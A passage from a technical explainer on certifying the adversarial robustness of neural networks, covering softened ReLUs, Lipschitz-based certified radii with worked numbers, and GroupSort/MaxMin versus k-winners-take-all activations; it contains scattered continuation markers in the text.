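As in Balestriero and Baraniuk's soft regions, the ReLU returns as β approaches 1.

Softening a network without retraining it can move the decision boundary. With β = 0.9 in the worked example, the smallest maximum-norm attack grows from 0.125 to about 0.139 at (0.5, 0), but shrinks from 0.05 to about 0.028 at (0.6, 0.2), which is in the other class. The score rises everywhere because the softened units output less than ReLUs do and both units have negative output weights. Softening can therefore make one class harder to attack and another easier, so a test of this early version would need to cover every class.

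Softening might also change how well an attack works without making the network harder to fool. A fair test would run AutoAttack on the softened network and also give it adversarial examples computed on the original network.

### Dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant

Other designs keep the boundaries but limit how steep the network can be. A function has Lipschitz constant C if moving the input by a distance r never changes the output by more than Cr. Let f again be the correct class's lead over a rival. Then

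f(x + d) ≥ f(x) − C‖d‖

The lead, also called the margin, stays above zero as long as the change is shorter than

f(x) / C

This is a certified radius. It follows from the limit on the network's slope and doesn't depend on the results of any attack, so gradient masking can't inflate it.

The number of boundaries the line crosses doesn't affect the lower bound either. In the identity for a continuous network, every slope gₖ has length at most C, so the sum is at least −C‖d‖.

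In the worked example, the function is steepest where both units are on. The slope there is (−2, −6), which has a length of about 6.32, so the certified radius at (0.5, 0) is 0.4/6.32, or about 0.063. The nearest adversarial example is about 0.16 away. The certified radius is smaller because it is calculated as if the slope were at its steepest all the way from the input. Splitting the second unit into a thousand copies, as in the fourth section, leaves the certified radius at 0.063.

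With many classes, the certified radius has to allow for one score falling while another rises. Suppose the vector of class scores has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and the two highest scores are 1.9 and 1.2. Their difference is 0.7 and can change up to √2 times as fast as the vector does, so the certified Euclidean radius is 0.7/√2, or about 0.49.

That radius is small by the standards of maximum-norm attacks. On CIFAR-10, a change of 8/255 in every colour value has a Euclidean length of about 1.74. A radius of 0.49 covers maximum-norm changes only up to about 2.3/255. Certifying 8/255 would require a lead of about 2.5.

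### Sorting instead of switching off

A network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 if none of its layers increases the distance between two inputs. ReLUs meet this condition, but they discard part of the signal, which makes it hard for the network to reach a slope of 1.

*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) uses an activation called GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, it is known as MaxMin and puts the larger value first. Because sorting only rearranges values, it preserves the distance between vectors in the same linear region and never increases the distance between any two vectors.

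The function |x| shows the difference between ReLU and MaxMin. Suppose the first layer computes x/√2 and −x/√2, which preserves distances. ReLU sets one of these values to zero and leaves the other as |x|/√2, so adding them with output weights of 1/√2 gives |x|/2. MaxMin keeps both values, |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and output weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2 give the full |x|. Both networks have a Lipschitz bound of 1, but the MaxMin network produces margins, and therefore certified radii, twice as large.

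GroupSort networks still have linear regions, with boundaries where two values in a group are equal. MaxMin can reproduce a ReLU by pairing z with 0, since the larger of the two is ReLU(z). *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) shows that, with groups of size k, a network of depth 2q + 1 can represent a function with k^q linear pieces, or 1,024 pieces for groups of four and a depth of 11. Having more pieces does not weaken the certificate, as long as the Lipschitz bound holds.

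The slope limit also leaves plenty of flexibility in principle. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that a family of 1-Lipschitz residual networks can approximate any scalar 1-Lipschitz function as closely as desired. But the limit still restricts a classifier. If two images from different classes are a distance r apart, their certified radii can't add up to more than r, because the label must change somewhere between them.

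### The same boundary with and without a jump

MaxMin and k-winners-take-all can have the same boundaries. For two positive inputs a and b, a k-winners-take-all layer with k = 1 outputs (a, 0) when a is larger and (0, b) when b is larger. MaxMin outputs (a, b) in the first case and (b, a) in the second, so both layers have their boundary at a = b.

At that boundary, an arbitrarily small change to the input can make the k-winners output jump from (a, 0) to (0, a), a distance of √2·a, so the layer has no finite Lipschitz constant. MaxMin's output approaches (a, a) from both sides, so it is continuous there and the certificate holds. The number of boundary crossings would be the same for both layers, although only MaxMin allows a guarantee.

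Grafting reduces the number of boundaries between linear regions, which makes robustness easier to prove but doesn't reliably make networks harder to fool. Smooth activations make the network's slope change gradually, and much of their benefit comes from better gradients during training. Lipschitz-bounded networks limit the size of the slope, which is enough to guarantee that sufficiently small changes to a correctly classified input won't change its classification.

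Limiting the slope also limits how much it can change, because two slopes of length at most C can't differ by more than 2C. Limiting only the change doesn't limit the slope, since a linear classifier can be steep even though its slope never changes.
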